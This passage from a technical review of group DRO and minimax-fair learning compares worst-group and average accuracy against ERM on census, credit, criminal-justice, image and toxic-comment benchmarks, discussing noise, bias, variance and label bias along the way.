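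Group DRO can nevertheless do needless harm in this case. Suppose again that B's labels are split between 0 and 2, so B's risk can't go below 1. Predicting 0 for A and 1 for B is still best, but predicting 0.9 for A raises A's risk from 0 to 0.81 and leaves the worst-group risk at 1. The two models are equally good under the minimax objective. Liang and colleagues show that whenever features reveal the group, the worse-off group's error can be at its minimum while the other group's error is anywhere between its own minimum and the worse-off group's error. A developer therefore needs a second rule, such as choosing the minimax model with the lowest average risk.

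Developers often may not use group membership as a feature. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney note in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) that lawyers commonly read US credit law as also ruling out separate models for different groups. Such a rule can force developers to trade accuracy for one group against accuracy for another in a shared model. However, other features may reveal the group anyway. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that consumption patterns predict a person's gender almost perfectly.

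For yes-or-no decisions, protecting the worst-off group need not reduce accuracy, even when the same score implies a different probability for each group. Liang and colleagues give an example with a score that is either high or low. Among people with a high score, 75% of the Red group and 67% of the Blue group are positive. Among people with a low score, the same percentages are negative. The best rule for both groups is to say "yes" only to high scores, which gives errors of 25% for Red and 33% for Blue. Group DRO with classification error as the loss would therefore not reduce accuracy. Equalising the errors would require ignoring the score, which raises both to 50%.

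### Noise, bias and variance

A limited model can bring the conflict back. Suppose the outcome rises with a feature in one group and falls with it in the other. Adding group membership to a linear model only shifts its line up or down, so both groups still share one slope unless the developer also lets the slope depend on the group. A limited model can also create a conflict when the true pattern is the same for everyone. If the pattern is a curve and the groups are at different ends of it, a different straight line fits each group best.

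Chen and colleagues separate these effects by considering all the models that a training method might produce from different random samples. The expected risk of group $g$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[R_g] = N_g + B_g + V_g$$

The noise, $N_g$, is the group's irreducible error, meaning the loss of the best possible predictor from the available features. With squared error, the bias, $B_g$, measures how far the average of the trained models' predictions is from the best predictor, and the variance, $V_g$, measures how much the predictions change from one training sample to another. The expected gap between two groups is the sum of their differences in the three parts. If the noise differs and the features stay the same, a model can close the gap only by adding bias or variance, which usually means making predictions worse for the better-served group.

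| Source of the gap | Remedy | What group DRO can do |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Record more informative features | Nothing for the noisier group |
| Bias | Use a more flexible model | Move error from one group to another |
| Variance | Collect more examples | Little, since large weights on a few examples usually add variance |

Developers can estimate variance by retraining on different samples of the data, but noise and bias are much harder to separate. Chen and colleagues note that no estimate of noise has a guaranteed rate of convergence without further assumptions about the data. On the Adult census data, one method estimated the error from noise at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. Learning curves, which show how error changes with the size of the training set, similarly suggested that the gap in false positive rates would be about 8 points even with unlimited data, twice the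 remaining gap in false negative rates.

A model that predicted readers' ratings of books from their reviews had a squared error of 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women. Chen and colleagues estimate that collecting more reviews of women's books might remove this gap entirely, which suggests that the gap comes from variance. They also tried training a separate classifier for each group, but both groups' errors rose because neither classifier could learn from the other group's examples. So group-specific models, which avoid the conflict when data are unlimited, can be worse for both groups when data are scarce.

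To find where better features might help, Chen and colleagues looked for kinds of people among whom error rates differed especially widely between groups. Among managers and executives in the census data, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54% of the high-earning women and 46% of the high-earning men. More detail about managerial jobs might therefore narrow the gap. Among intensive-care patients with cancer, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups.

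*Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) proves that an extra feature makes a group's positive and negative cases easier to separate exactly when it carries information about the outcome that the existing features lack. In the paper's example, qualified applicants from both groups average 4 on an exam. Unqualified applicants average 0 in the advantaged group and 1 in the disadvantaged group, and scores within each set have a standard deviation of 1. If half of each group is qualified, the best cut-off for each group gives an error rate of 2.3% for the advantaged group and 6.7% for the disadvantaged group. A second test, on which qualified applicants in the disadvantaged group average one point more than unqualified ones, would lower that group's error rate to 5.7%.

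Limited data can also shift the balance between groups without much effect on the average. Suppose the best slope for predicting an outcome from one feature is 1 for the Red group and 0 for Blue, and the developer gives the groups equal weight. If the feature varies equally in both groups, the best shared slope is 0.5, and each group's extra risk is 0.25. If, by chance, the feature's mean square is 50% too high in the Red sample, the fitted slope becomes 0.6. Red's extra risk then falls to 0.16 and Blue's rises to 0.36, but the average rises only to 0.26. Fallah and colleagues prove that such shifts occur even with the estimator that has the smallest worst-case loss, and find the same pattern in logistic regression. A developer who has chosen a point on the front may therefore get a model that favours one group more than intended.

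Their results also imply that when the groups' best models are similar, developers should sample more from groups that have more weight in the objective, noisier outcomes or more variable features. When the best models differ a lot, roughly equal samples are better, because errors in estimating how the features vary do more harm. Fallah and colleagues stress that a group's share of the sample is separate from its weight in the objective, so a developer can collect many more examples from a small group to learn about it while keeping its weight at its population share.

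### Capping every group's error

Instead of minimising the highest group error, a developer can set a limit on it. Diana and colleagues do this with MinimaxFairRelaxed, which solves

$$\min_h \; \epsilon(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \epsilon_k(h) \le \gamma \;\text{ for every group } k$$

where $\epsilon(h)$ is the overall error, $\epsilon_k(h)$ is the error on group $k$, and $\gamma$ is the cap (not a group's share, as before). Because it minimises overall error among the models that meet the cap, it also supplies the second rule that plain minimax training lacks.

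The algorithm keeps a penalty $\lambda_k$ for each group, starting at zero. Each round has two steps:

1. Train a model that minimises $\sum_k (p_k + \lambda_k)\,\epsilon_k(h)$, where $p_k$ is the group's share of the data.
2. Add $\eta_t(\epsilon_k - \gamma)$ to each group's penalty, where $\eta_t$ is a step size that shrinks over the rounds, and reset any negative penalty to zero.

The first round is ordinary ERM. After that, a group above the cap gains weight, and a group below it loses any extra weight but keeps at least its population share. In MinimaxFair, a group's weight can fall almost to zero. Like MinimaxFair, the algorithm returns a random choice among the models from all rounds.

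The table shows the two-group example under different caps. The last column gives the rate at which average risk rises as the developer lowers the cap slightly. This rate equals B's final penalty.

| Cap | Prediction | A's risk | B's risk | Average risk | Price of a lower cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 (ERM) | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.64 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| 0.49 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
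| 0.36 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 (group DRO) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.8 |

A small move away from ERM adds almost nothing to the average risk, because ERM minimises that risk and a smooth curve is flat at its minimum. The average risk here is $0.09 + (t - 0.1)^2$ for a prediction $t$, so it barely rises as $t$ first moves away from 0.1, while B's risk falls straight away. The same holds whenever the risks change smoothly and the worst-served group's risk is not also at its minimum. The curves that Diana and colleagues traced for violent crime and bank marketing have this shape, with each further reduction in the highest group error adding more to the overall error than the last.

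To draw such a curve, they first run MinimaxFair to find the lowest feasible cap, and take the worst-group error under ERM as the highest useful one. They then run the relaxed algorithm for several caps in between. Each round trains a new model, so the computing time adds up. The relaxed algorithm also has a far higher proven bound on the number of rounds than MinimaxFair. With two groups, the bound for getting within 0.05 of the optimum is about 16 million, although practical runs may need far fewer.

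Their COMPAS curve, which caps each group's false positive rate, shows why overall error alone is a poor guide to how much the cap weakens the model. Tightening the cap from 0.05 to zero raises the overall error from 0.39 to 0.44. A model can meet the zero cap by predicting that nobody will reoffend, and its error is then the share of people who did. An error of 0.39 is only about five points better, so the model is already weak at a cap of 0.05. With so few false positives allowed, most of its errors must be reoffenders it missed, roughly four in five of all reoffenders. A court might accept this to avoid detaining people wrongly, but the model would have little use as a predictor. The curve also describes the training data, and group labels were among the features, so the loss of accuracy may be greater on new defendants or without those labels.

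### When the recorded data are biased

Accuracy normally means agreement with the recorded labels. Suppose half of a group is qualified for a job, but past recruiters rejected a fifth of the qualified people, who are therefore labelled unqualified in the data. A model that judges everyone correctly would score 90% on this group, and one that reproduces the recruiters' mistakes would score 100%. If the group is 10% of the population, the correct model would appear one point less accurate overall.

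In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) tested how biased labels affect the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. They treated the COMPAS reoffending labels as true, added artificial errors that depended on the protected group, and trained classifiers on the altered labels. The fairer classifiers were less accurate when measured against the altered labels but more accurate when measured against the original ones, and this advantage grew with the number of errors. For this experiment they had removed some records so that both groups reoffended at the same rate. On the full data, where the rates differ, the fairer classifiers were less accurate even against the original labels when the added bias was small, and became more accurate only when it was large.

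*ABCFair* (2024) found the same reversal in a real dataset on school performance that has both biased and unbiased labels. Methods that kept more accuracy on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones. Small amounts of label bias can have a large effect. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), marking some of the disadvantaged group's positive cases as negative changed the measured gaps between groups much more than reducing that group's share of the data did.

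These results do not carry over directly to DRO. Wick and colleagues aimed for equal rates of positive decisions across groups. That goal does not depend on the labels and can correct errors in them if the groups really are alike. Group DRO measures each group's risk against the recorded labels, so it may fit their errors instead of correcting them. Martinez and colleagues restrict their method to problems with trustworthy labels.

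Dutta and colleagues make a different objection, for cases where the labels are correct but the features describe one group less accurately. In their exam example, the most accurate cut-off is 2 for the advantaged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group, and qualified applicants from the disadvantaged group are more likely to fail. Lowering that group's cut-off to 2 makes qualified applicants in both groups equally likely to fail, but raises the disadvantaged group's error from 6.7% to 9.1%. If the exam had measured both groups equally well, so that unqualified applicants in both averaged 0, the disadvantaged group's error would be 2.3% with a cut-off of 2 and 3.7% with a cut-off of 2.5. Dutta and colleagues prove that such an ideal population always exists, and argue that researchers should measure accuracy on it.

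The proof only weakly supports ignoring the loss of accuracy. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that more than one ideal population can satisfy their conditions, so the data don't determine which is right. More importantly, real applicants take the exam as it is. With a cut-off of 2, about 16% of unqualified applicants in the disadvantaged group would pass, up from 7%, and since the labels are correct, those are real mistakes. Someone might accept them for the sake of equal opportunity, but they are still a drawback of the decision.

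For biased labels, the difficulty is practical, since true labels are rarely available. Wick and colleagues therefore had to simulate theirs, and *ABCFair* calls for more datasets with both biased and true labels. A developer can still bound the measurement error. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the test labels is wrong, any classifier's measured accuracy is within $\varepsilon$ of its true accuracy, so the measured drop in accuracy between two models is within $2\varepsilon$ of the true drop. In the recruitment example, 1% of all labels are wrong, and the correct model appears one percentage point less accurate than the model that copies the recruiters when it is actually one point more accurate. A measured drop of five points in that population would mean a true drop of at least three.

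## Measured costs on census, credit and justice data

In tables of personal records, the conflict between groups is usually weak. When groups are defined by sex, race or age, training for the worst-off group raises or lowers worst-group and average accuracy by a few points at most. The worst group gains much more, and average accuracy falls more clearly, when the group definition also includes the outcome.

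Most of the evidence comes from a few public datasets. Adult, which uses data from the 1994 US census, is for predicting who earns more than 50,000 dollars. Researchers have since built larger replacements from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey (ACS). German Credit classes each of 1,000 borrowers as a good or bad risk.

### Tree ensembles against DRO

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt ran the broadest comparison, testing more than 340,000 combinations of model and settings on eight datasets (*Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, 2022). They split each dataset into four groups by two binary attributes, usually race and sex, which the models could also use as features.

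The comparison covered 17 kinds of model. Seven were neural networks with a robust training objective, including group DRO, CVaR and chi-square DRO, and the trimmed versions from DORO. Three were fairness methods applied to boosted trees, and three were ordinary baselines, among them a neural network trained with ERM. The remaining four were tree ensembles with no objective beyond average loss. A decision tree sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions about their features and gives everyone with the same answers the same prediction. A random forest averages many such trees. Gradient boosting, which LightGBM and XGBoost implement, adds trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors that remain.

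Gardner and colleagues tuned their models unusually thoroughly, trying 405 settings for the ordinary network. For group DRO, they combined each of those with four step sizes for the group weights, making 1,620 settings. The penalties went up to 1, as strong as those that made group DRO work on images. The table gives the highest worst-group accuracy, in percent, that any setting reached, and includes untuned LightGBM.

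| Data (what the model predicts) | Records | Network, ERM | Network, group DRO | LightGBM, default | LightGBM, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income (high income) | 499,350 | 79.1 | 78.3 | 79.3 | 79.8 |
| ACS Public Coverage (public health insurance) | 341,487 | 73.8 | 71.8 | 73.8 | 74.5 |
| Health survey (diabetes) | 175,745 | 85.4 | 85.5 | 83.4 | 87.0 |
| University records (below-median grade) | 169,032 | 72.1 | 70.2 | 72.5 | 73.9 |
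| Adult (high income) | 48,845 | 81.4 | 80.7 | 83.4 | 83.7 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 7,215 | 71.5 | 68.2 | 66.7 | 71.8 |
| Communities and Crime (high crime rate) | 1,994 | 78.7 | 81.6 | 65.8 | 83.6 |
| German Credit (credit risk) | 1,000 | 75.0 | 78.9 | 60.0 | 84.2 |

Tuned LightGBM beat group DRO on every dataset. XGBoost was significantly better than group DRO and chi-square DRO, both overall and for the worst group, on ACS Income, ACS Public Coverage and the university records. A fairness constraint beat the best tree ensemble by about a point on Adult, as did a penalty on uneven losses on COMPAS. But at each method's most accurate setting, none had significantly higher worst-group accuracy than the trees.

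The comparison between the two networks is more informative about DRO, because only the training objective differs. Group DRO had lower worst-group accuracy than ERM on five datasets, matched it on the health survey, and had higher worst-group accuracy on the two smallest datasets. Its best overall accuracy was also 0.5 to 2.2 points lower than ERM's on five datasets. CVaR training without group labels did far worse, with worst-group accuracy of 58.2% on ACS Income and 49.2% on the university records. The trimmed version reached 78.8% on ACS Income, which is consistent with the explanation that outliers and wrong labels mislead plain CVaR.

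The results on the small datasets are not very reliable. The figures are the best of hundreds or thousands of attempts, apparently judged on the test data, so luck inflates them. The German Credit test set also has only 100 people, and in a group of 19, the difference between LightGBM's 84.2% and group DRO's 78.9% would be one person.

Gardner and colleagues also found that tree ensembles depend less on tuning. On four of the five largest datasets, LightGBM with its default settings performed better on the worst group than the best of the 1,620 group DRO models. On the three smallest datasets, the defaults did badly. Trees are also cheaper to tune. On ACS Income, a search over 12,000 XGBoost settings took one day on a CPU, while 3,250 settings of chi-square DRO took 58 days of GPU time. At the cloud prices the paper assumes, the XGBoost search would cost about $74 and the DRO search about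 $10,000.

For a given kind of model, settings with high overall accuracy also tended to have high worst-group accuracy, with a median correlation of 0.87. A developer who picks the most accurate model will therefore usually do well for the worst group too. This was not true of the image datasets with spurious correlations. Picking the model with the lowest CVaR instead led to significantly lower worst-group accuracy for group DRO and chi-square DRO, but made little difference for XGBoost.

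### Why trees might serve every group well

Gardner and colleagues offer only conjectures about the cause. They think trees probably do well on each group because they do well on tabular data generally. Trees may also be better suited to patterns that differ between groups, or averaging many trees may help. The experiment can't separate the effect of the model from that of the objective, because they could run DRO only with neural networks. The DRO algorithms adjust a model's parameters by gradient steps, and ordinary tree-building has no such parameters.

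Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023) give part of the answer in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?* They prove that if the features reveal each person's group, the conflict disappears for any family of models that can combine any two of its members, using one for some people and the other for the rest. A tree can do this by splitting on sex first and growing a different tree on each side, but a linear model can't.

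Under these conditions, ERM already gives every group the lowest training loss the model family allows. Suppose another model in the family had a lower loss for women than the ERM model. Using that model for women and the ERM model for men would reduce the women's loss and leave the men's unchanged. This would lower the average loss, which ERM already minimises, so no such model exists. The argument covers only training loss, and with few women in the data, their part of the model could still overfit.

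Singh and colleagues then compared ERM with MinimaxFair, Diana and colleagues' algorithm, on 36 combinations of dataset and grouping. Of these, 24 used ACS data on income, employment and health insurance in New York, California, Texas and Indiana. They tested five kinds of model, with the group included as a feature. For all five, ERM's worst-group accuracy on new data was on average less than one percentage point below MinimaxFair's, a statistically significant result. They could not show that the two methods were equivalent, partly because MinimaxFair sometimes did much worse than ERM, especially with neural networks.

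An average over 36 comparisons can hide a dataset on which minimax training helps, and two thirds of these comparisons use the same survey. The theorem also doesn't explain why ERM did about as well as minimax training in logistic regression, which can't fit a different rule to each group. The most likely reason is that the best rules for different groups are similar in these data, in which case even a simple model has to make little trade-off between groups.

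Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024), in the paper introducing the fairness toolkit *OxonFair*, regard minimax training and ERM as giving indistinguishable results for flexible models such as boosted trees, provided that the groups do not depend on the outcome. They rely on Singh and colleagues for this and do not test it separately.

### Adult and German Credit by sex and race

The earlier experiments of Martinez and colleagues fit this pattern. On Adult, men make up 68% of the data and are the group with lower accuracy. Logistic regression was 80.5% accurate for men and 92.3% for women with ERM, and 81.0% and 91.9% with minimax training. Minimax training raised men's accuracy by half a point and lowered women's by 0.4 points, about as much as the results varied between the five random splits of the data. A neural network with minimax training scored 81.3% for men and 92.1% for women, but comparing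 it with the ERM logistic regression changes both the model and the objective.

Average accuracy rose by about 0.2 points because the worst-served group was also the majority. Log loss fell from 0.411 to 0.395 for men and stayed at 0.204 for women. Minimax training therefore had a lower average loss than ERM, which is unexpected because ERM is meant to minimise average loss. Either the ERM model had not quite reached its minimum or it generalised slightly less well, and neither would be a reason to expect the same gain elsewhere.

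On the Adult dataset, with groups defined by ethnicity as well as sex, minimax training left the worst-group accuracy of logistic regression unchanged. Average accuracy was 84.5%, compared with 84.7% with ERM.

On German Credit, minimax training raised women's accuracy from 70.7% to 72.5% and men's from 71.2% to 71.6%. The standard deviations across splits were 7.3 and 5.5 points for women and 4.5 and 2.8 for men, so these differences could easily be chance. The dataset is so small that holding out a fifth of it for testing leaves about 60 women in the test set, which gives their accuracy a standard error of about six points from sampling alone. Since 70% of the people in the data are good risks, a model that approves everyone would do about as well as these models.

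### Larger gains when the outcome defines the groups

When high earners and low earners count as separate groups, even flexible models face a conflict between groups, because no feature reveals the outcome in advance. *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues, 2020) proposed training at each step on an example from whichever group is currently worst off. Delaney and colleagues ran a variant with XGBoost on Adult, using four groups that combined sex and income. On new data, minimax training raised worst-group accuracy from 59.6% with ERM to 77.9%, while average accuracy fell from 86.6% to 84.1%.

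The paper's own toolkit did better than minimax training without changing how the model is trained. It takes an ERM model and chooses a separate decision threshold for each sex on validation data, which gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.5% and an average of 84.6%. This supports the suspicion that much of the benefit from groups of this kind comes from moving the threshold. However, the toolkit needs each person's sex, or a guess at it, to make a prediction. The paper gives no error bars for this comparison, so the 2.6-point lead over minimax training is less certain than the gain of about 20 points over ERM.

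Boosted trees can also be trained directly for the worst group. *M²FGB* (Pereira, Valdrighi and Raimundo, 2025) minimises a weighted sum of the average loss and the worst group's loss, and updates the group weights each time it adds a tree. The main experiments measured the worst group's true positive rate instead of its accuracy. The datasets were German Credit, COMPAS, a Brazilian school exam and an ACS income dataset with over a million people in eight groups by race and gender.

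On the exam and ACS data, ordinary LightGBM had a poor worst-group true positive rate, whatever weight the researchers gave that rate against accuracy when choosing settings. The new method could raise the rate, but it lost more accuracy as the rate rose. On the exam's training data, the rate reached almost 75%, compared with less than 50% for LightGBM. Giving the rate too much weight when choosing settings produced useless models that predicted a positive outcome for everyone. Pereira and colleagues do not report results for LightGBM with a lower decision threshold, so it is unclear how much the new objective contributed.

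They also tested regression, predicting students' exam scores with groups defined without the outcome. Giving the worst group more weight when choosing settings increased that group's error on new data, perhaps because the group was small and the chosen settings fit chance variation. The method's practical advantage is speed. It took 2 to 4 times as long as LightGBM, while MinimaxFair took 12 to 42 times as long, even with logistic regression as its model.

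The largest gain on Adult came in Konti and colleagues' experiment, where worst-group accuracy rose from 8% with ERM to 56% with group DRO. DRO without group labels did worse than ERM, at 3%. These results differ so much from the others because the six groups combine race with income and the mix of education levels changed between training and testing.

About 24% of people in the data are high earners, and only about 1% are Black high earners. A model that labels nearly everyone a low earner is correct for about three quarters of people, but its accuracy is close to zero in every high-earning group. The ERM model came close to doing this, with an accuracy of almost 100% for its best group and 54.7% on average over the six groups. This implies that it recognised roughly one high earner in ten.

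Yet defining groups partly by income does not by itself reduce ERM's worst-group accuracy to 8%, because Delaney and colleagues' ERM model scored 59.6% on its worst group. Differences between the groups may explain part of the gap, but the rest probably reflects the shift in education and a weak ERM model. If ERM correctly classified a tenth of high earners and nearly all low earners, its accuracy across the population was about 78%, while Gardner and colleagues' tuned ERM network reached 85.7% on the same dataset. Konti and colleagues trained their own method for only 200 gradient steps on the full training data. If they trained ERM for the same number of steps, training may have stopped long before the model could identify high earners.

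Their average accuracy counts all six groups equally, so its rise from 54.7% with ERM to 69.5% with group DRO does not show that accuracy rose for the population. Population accuracy may well have fallen, because low-earning white people make up 64% of the data and group DRO was at most about 82% accurate in any group. The experiment shows that group DRO can correct a model that fails on high earners, but it gives little evidence about whether group DRO would improve a well-trained model.

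### When places are limited

Many public agencies use predictions to decide whom to help with a fixed budget, and they care more about how many of the people they select need help than about overall accuracy. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied such problems in several policy areas, using methods other than DRO. They found that making the selection fairer reduced accuracy only negligibly. This held across policy areas, over time, and for different numbers of places and sizes of the protected groups. They had found the same in an earlier study of a Los Angeles programme that offers social services to keep people out of jail.

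The loss can be so small because the people swapped may have similar chances of needing help. Suppose an agency has 100 places and replaces ten people just above the cut-off with ten people from an underserved group just below it. If the first ten each have a 50% chance of needing help and the second ten each have a 48% chance, the expected number of correct choices falls by only 0.2. The loss would be larger if the agency had to go far down the list, for instance because the model gives nearly everyone in that group a low score.

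These findings support the view that fairness can be achieved in practice with little loss of accuracy, but they are not evidence about DRO. DRO changes every prediction, whereas adjusting a selection near the cut-off leaves the model unchanged. The agencies' problems also involve real decisions, while predicting Adult's income threshold has no practical use.

### The changes side by side

Each row of the next table compares group DRO or another minimax method with ERM, using the same kind of model for both. Changes are in percentage points of accuracy. For Gardner and colleagues, each change is the difference between the two methods' best scores, so the worst-group and average figures can come from different settings. For Martinez and colleagues' groupings by sex, the averages weight each group's accuracy by its share of the data.

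| Data | Groups | Source and model | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS Income | Race × sex | Gardner and colleagues, network | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| ACS Public Coverage | Race × sex | Gardner and colleagues, network | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| Adult | Race × sex | Gardner and colleagues, network | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Adult | Sex | Martinez and colleagues, logistic regression | +0.5 | +0.2 |
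| Adult | Ethnicity × sex | Martinez and colleagues, logistic regression | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| COMPAS | Race × sex | Gardner and colleagues, network | −3.3 | −2.2 |
| Communities and Crime | Race × income level | Gardner and colleagues, network | +2.9 | +1.5 |
| German Credit | Age × sex | Gardner and colleagues, network | +3.9 | 0.0 |
| German Credit | Sex | Martinez and colleagues, logistic regression | +0.9 | +0.8 |
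| Adult | Sex × outcome | Delaney and colleagues, XGBoost | +18.3 | −2.5 |
| Adult, education shifted | Race × outcome | Konti and colleagues, network | +47.9 | Not reported for the population's mix |

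## Measured costs on images, text and recommendations

The largest gains from group DRO come from images and text. On the CelebA blond-hair task, Sagawa and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy from 47.8% to 88.9%, while average accuracy fell by two percentage points. Much of that advantage disappeared when another team tuned ERM more thoroughly, and balancing the groups did about as well as group DRO on three of the four standard datasets. Group DRO still lowers average accuracy by two to four points on photographs and online comments.

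### Shortcuts and small groups

A gap between groups in these datasets can arise because group and label are correlated in the training data, so the model uses the group as a shortcut, or because a group is small or hard to predict. Many datasets have both problems. In the CelebA training photographs, 24.2% of the women are blond but only 2.0% of the men, according to counts in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021). Blond men are therefore both rare and an exception to a pattern the model can exploit.

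Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, measured how closely group and label go together, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfectly matched). The bird photographs of Waterbirds scored 0.87, CelebA 0.31, the sentence pairs of MultiNLI 0.25 and the online comments of CivilComments 0.19. Waterbirds is the clearest case of a shortcut, but only CelebA and CivilComments involve people. The shortcut explains much of the gap on CelebA and probably less on CivilComments.

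### Group DRO against balancing

Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each dataset and ran every combination five times. They chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Besides ERM and group DRO, they tested balanced sampling, which draws from each group equally often, and subsampling, which discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest. They also tried sampling equally from each class, which needs no group labels in training. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

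| Training | CelebA | CivilComments | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 61.3 | 85.5 | 67.6 |
| Balanced sampling of classes | 82.9 | 67.5 | 86.1 | 68.0 |
| Balanced sampling of groups | 84.3 | 72.0 | 87.6 | 69.6 |
| Subsampling of groups | 85.6 | 71.8 | 89.1 | 68.9 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 69.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 |

Group DRO's lead over ERM on CelebA is 7 points here, compared with 41 in the original experiment. Group DRO scored about the same in both, so the difference comes almost entirely from ERM's score. Sagawa and colleagues tuned the penalty and stopping point, while Idrissi and colleagues also varied the learning rate and batch size. ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA is unusually sensitive to such choices. Yang and colleagues got 62.6% from a search of 16 combinations, and Kirichenko and colleagues got 46.9%. A large reported gain over ERM may therefore reflect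 the baseline as much as the new method.

Idrissi and colleagues compared methods that used group labels in training and found a statistically significant difference only on MultiNLI. Subsampling kept 5,548 of the 162,770 CelebA photographs and about 51,000 of the 269,038 comments, yet it came within two points of group DRO on one dataset and beat it by two points on the other. It took five minutes per pass through the data, compared with 39 for group DRO, and depended much less on regularisation. When the researchers considered only weakly regularised models, average worst-group accuracy over the four datasets fell by 10.3 points for group DRO and 1.5 points for subsampling.

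On MultiNLI, group DRO beat the next best method by 8.4 points. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this is because the shortcut is mild. Only about 7% of the training pairs contain a negation in the second sentence, so a model has to learn other patterns. Balancing all six groups loses too much information to remove a correlation that affects few examples. Subsampling, for instance, leaves 9,126 of 206,175 pairs. Group DRO can instead raise a small group's weight only as much as its loss requires. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the earlier finding that balancing lowered worst-group accuracy on the same data.

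### The value of group labels in validation

Every score in the table comes from a model chosen using validation data with group labels. When Idrissi and colleagues instead chose models by average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ERM, 14.9 for group DRO and 10.4 for subsampling, averaged over the four datasets. Group DRO's score dropped from 80.5% to 65.6%, below the 73.5% that ERM reached with group labels in validation. Judging by these benchmarks, a developer who can label only a few thousand people by group should probably use those labels to choose a model.

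A developer with no group labels can still select a model by its worst-class accuracy, as Gourabathina and colleagues did. Yang and colleagues compared this and other selection rules with an ideal rule that picks the model with the best worst-group accuracy on the test data. Over 12 datasets, selecting by worst-class accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 2.4 points below the ideal on average, while selecting by overall accuracy gave one 10.2 points below. The gaps were larger on CelebA, at 5.0 and 18.6 points, probably because blond men are only 6% of the blond class.

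### Toxic comments that mention identities

*WILDS* (2020) is a benchmark of ten datasets in which the test conditions differ from the training conditions in realistic ways. In one, CivilComments, a classifier must decide whether an online comment is toxic. A model may learn to treat any mention of groups such as Muslims or gay people as a sign of toxicity. The benchmark therefore separates the toxic and non-toxic comments that mention each of eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and white), and scores a model by its accuracy on the worst of the resulting 16 groups.

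An ERM model was 92.2% accurate on average and 56.0% accurate on its worst group. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 70.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues report almost the same worst-group figures, with average accuracies of 92.1% for ERM and 88.9% for group DRO. Group DRO thus raised worst-group accuracy by about 14 points and lowered average accuracy by about three.

Average accuracy is a poor guide on this task because 88.7% of the training comments are not toxic. A classifier that labelled every comment non-toxic would misclassify every toxic comment, yet its average accuracy would be about the same as group DRO's.

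Balancing seems to explain much of the gain here too. The benchmark's developers also tested two methods that push a network to treat all groups alike internally, and these reached 65.6% and 66.3% on the worst group. They attributed those gains to their code sampling the minority groups more often. Group DRO scored lower than ERM on all nine other datasets. Those tasks mostly require a model to work in places absent from the training data, such as new hospitals, and giving more weight to the worst training hospital does little to help at an unfamiliar one.

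A smaller loss of average accuracy may be possible. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) describes Fish, a method favouring training steps that help several groups at once. On CivilComments, Fish's worst-group accuracy was 4 points higher than the best earlier baseline's, and its average accuracy was within one standard deviation of ERM's. ERM still had the highest average accuracy and the lowest worst-group accuracy of the methods compared.

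### Which gaps robust training narrows

Yang and colleagues ran the widest comparison, with 20 algorithms, 12 datasets of images, text and clinical records, and more than 10,000 trained models. They distinguish four ways in which groups can differ between training and testing:

- **Spurious correlation:** an attribute goes with a label in training but not in testing.
- **Attribute imbalance:** some attributes are much rarer than others in training.
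- **Class imbalance:** some labels are much rarer than others in training.
- **Attribute generalisation:** some attributes in the test data never occur in training.

Without group labels, the algorithms consistently improved worst-group accuracy over ERM when the main problem was a spurious correlation or a rare class. They helped little when some attributes were rare, and did worse than ERM when attributes were missing from training. To see why, the researchers split each network into its internal features and final classifier, and balanced the training of one part at a time. Balancing the classifier helped by 8.1 points under spurious correlation and 11.9 under class imbalance, but did nothing for rare attributes. Balancing the features helped with rare attributes, but only by 1.1 points. ERM probably learns usable features for groups that don't fit a spurious correlation, but has too few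 examples to learn them for groups that are simply rare.

This result is limited evidence about group DRO, because the researchers had no group labels and had to run it over classes instead. With group labels, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI from 66.8% to 76.0% and left average accuracy unchanged at about 81%. Yang and colleagues class MultiNLI as a case of attribute imbalance, so group DRO can sometimes help a rare group a good deal. It made almost no difference on NICO++ (37.6% for ERM and 37.8% for group DRO). That dataset contains photographs of 60 kinds of object in six settings, with some combinations missing from training.

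### What else changes when the worst group improves

The same experiments show what got worse in exchange for these gains on the two datasets about people. In the next table, the methods that need group labels had them in training. Precision is the share of cases given a label that really have it. The table gives it for the class where it is lowest, which is almost certainly "blond" in one dataset and "toxic" in the other. Calibration error is the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy. All figures are percentages.

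| Data | Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Lowest precision | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ERM | 95.1 | 62.6 | 76.4 | 3.3 |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 91.4 | 89.0 | 61.5 | 8.0 |
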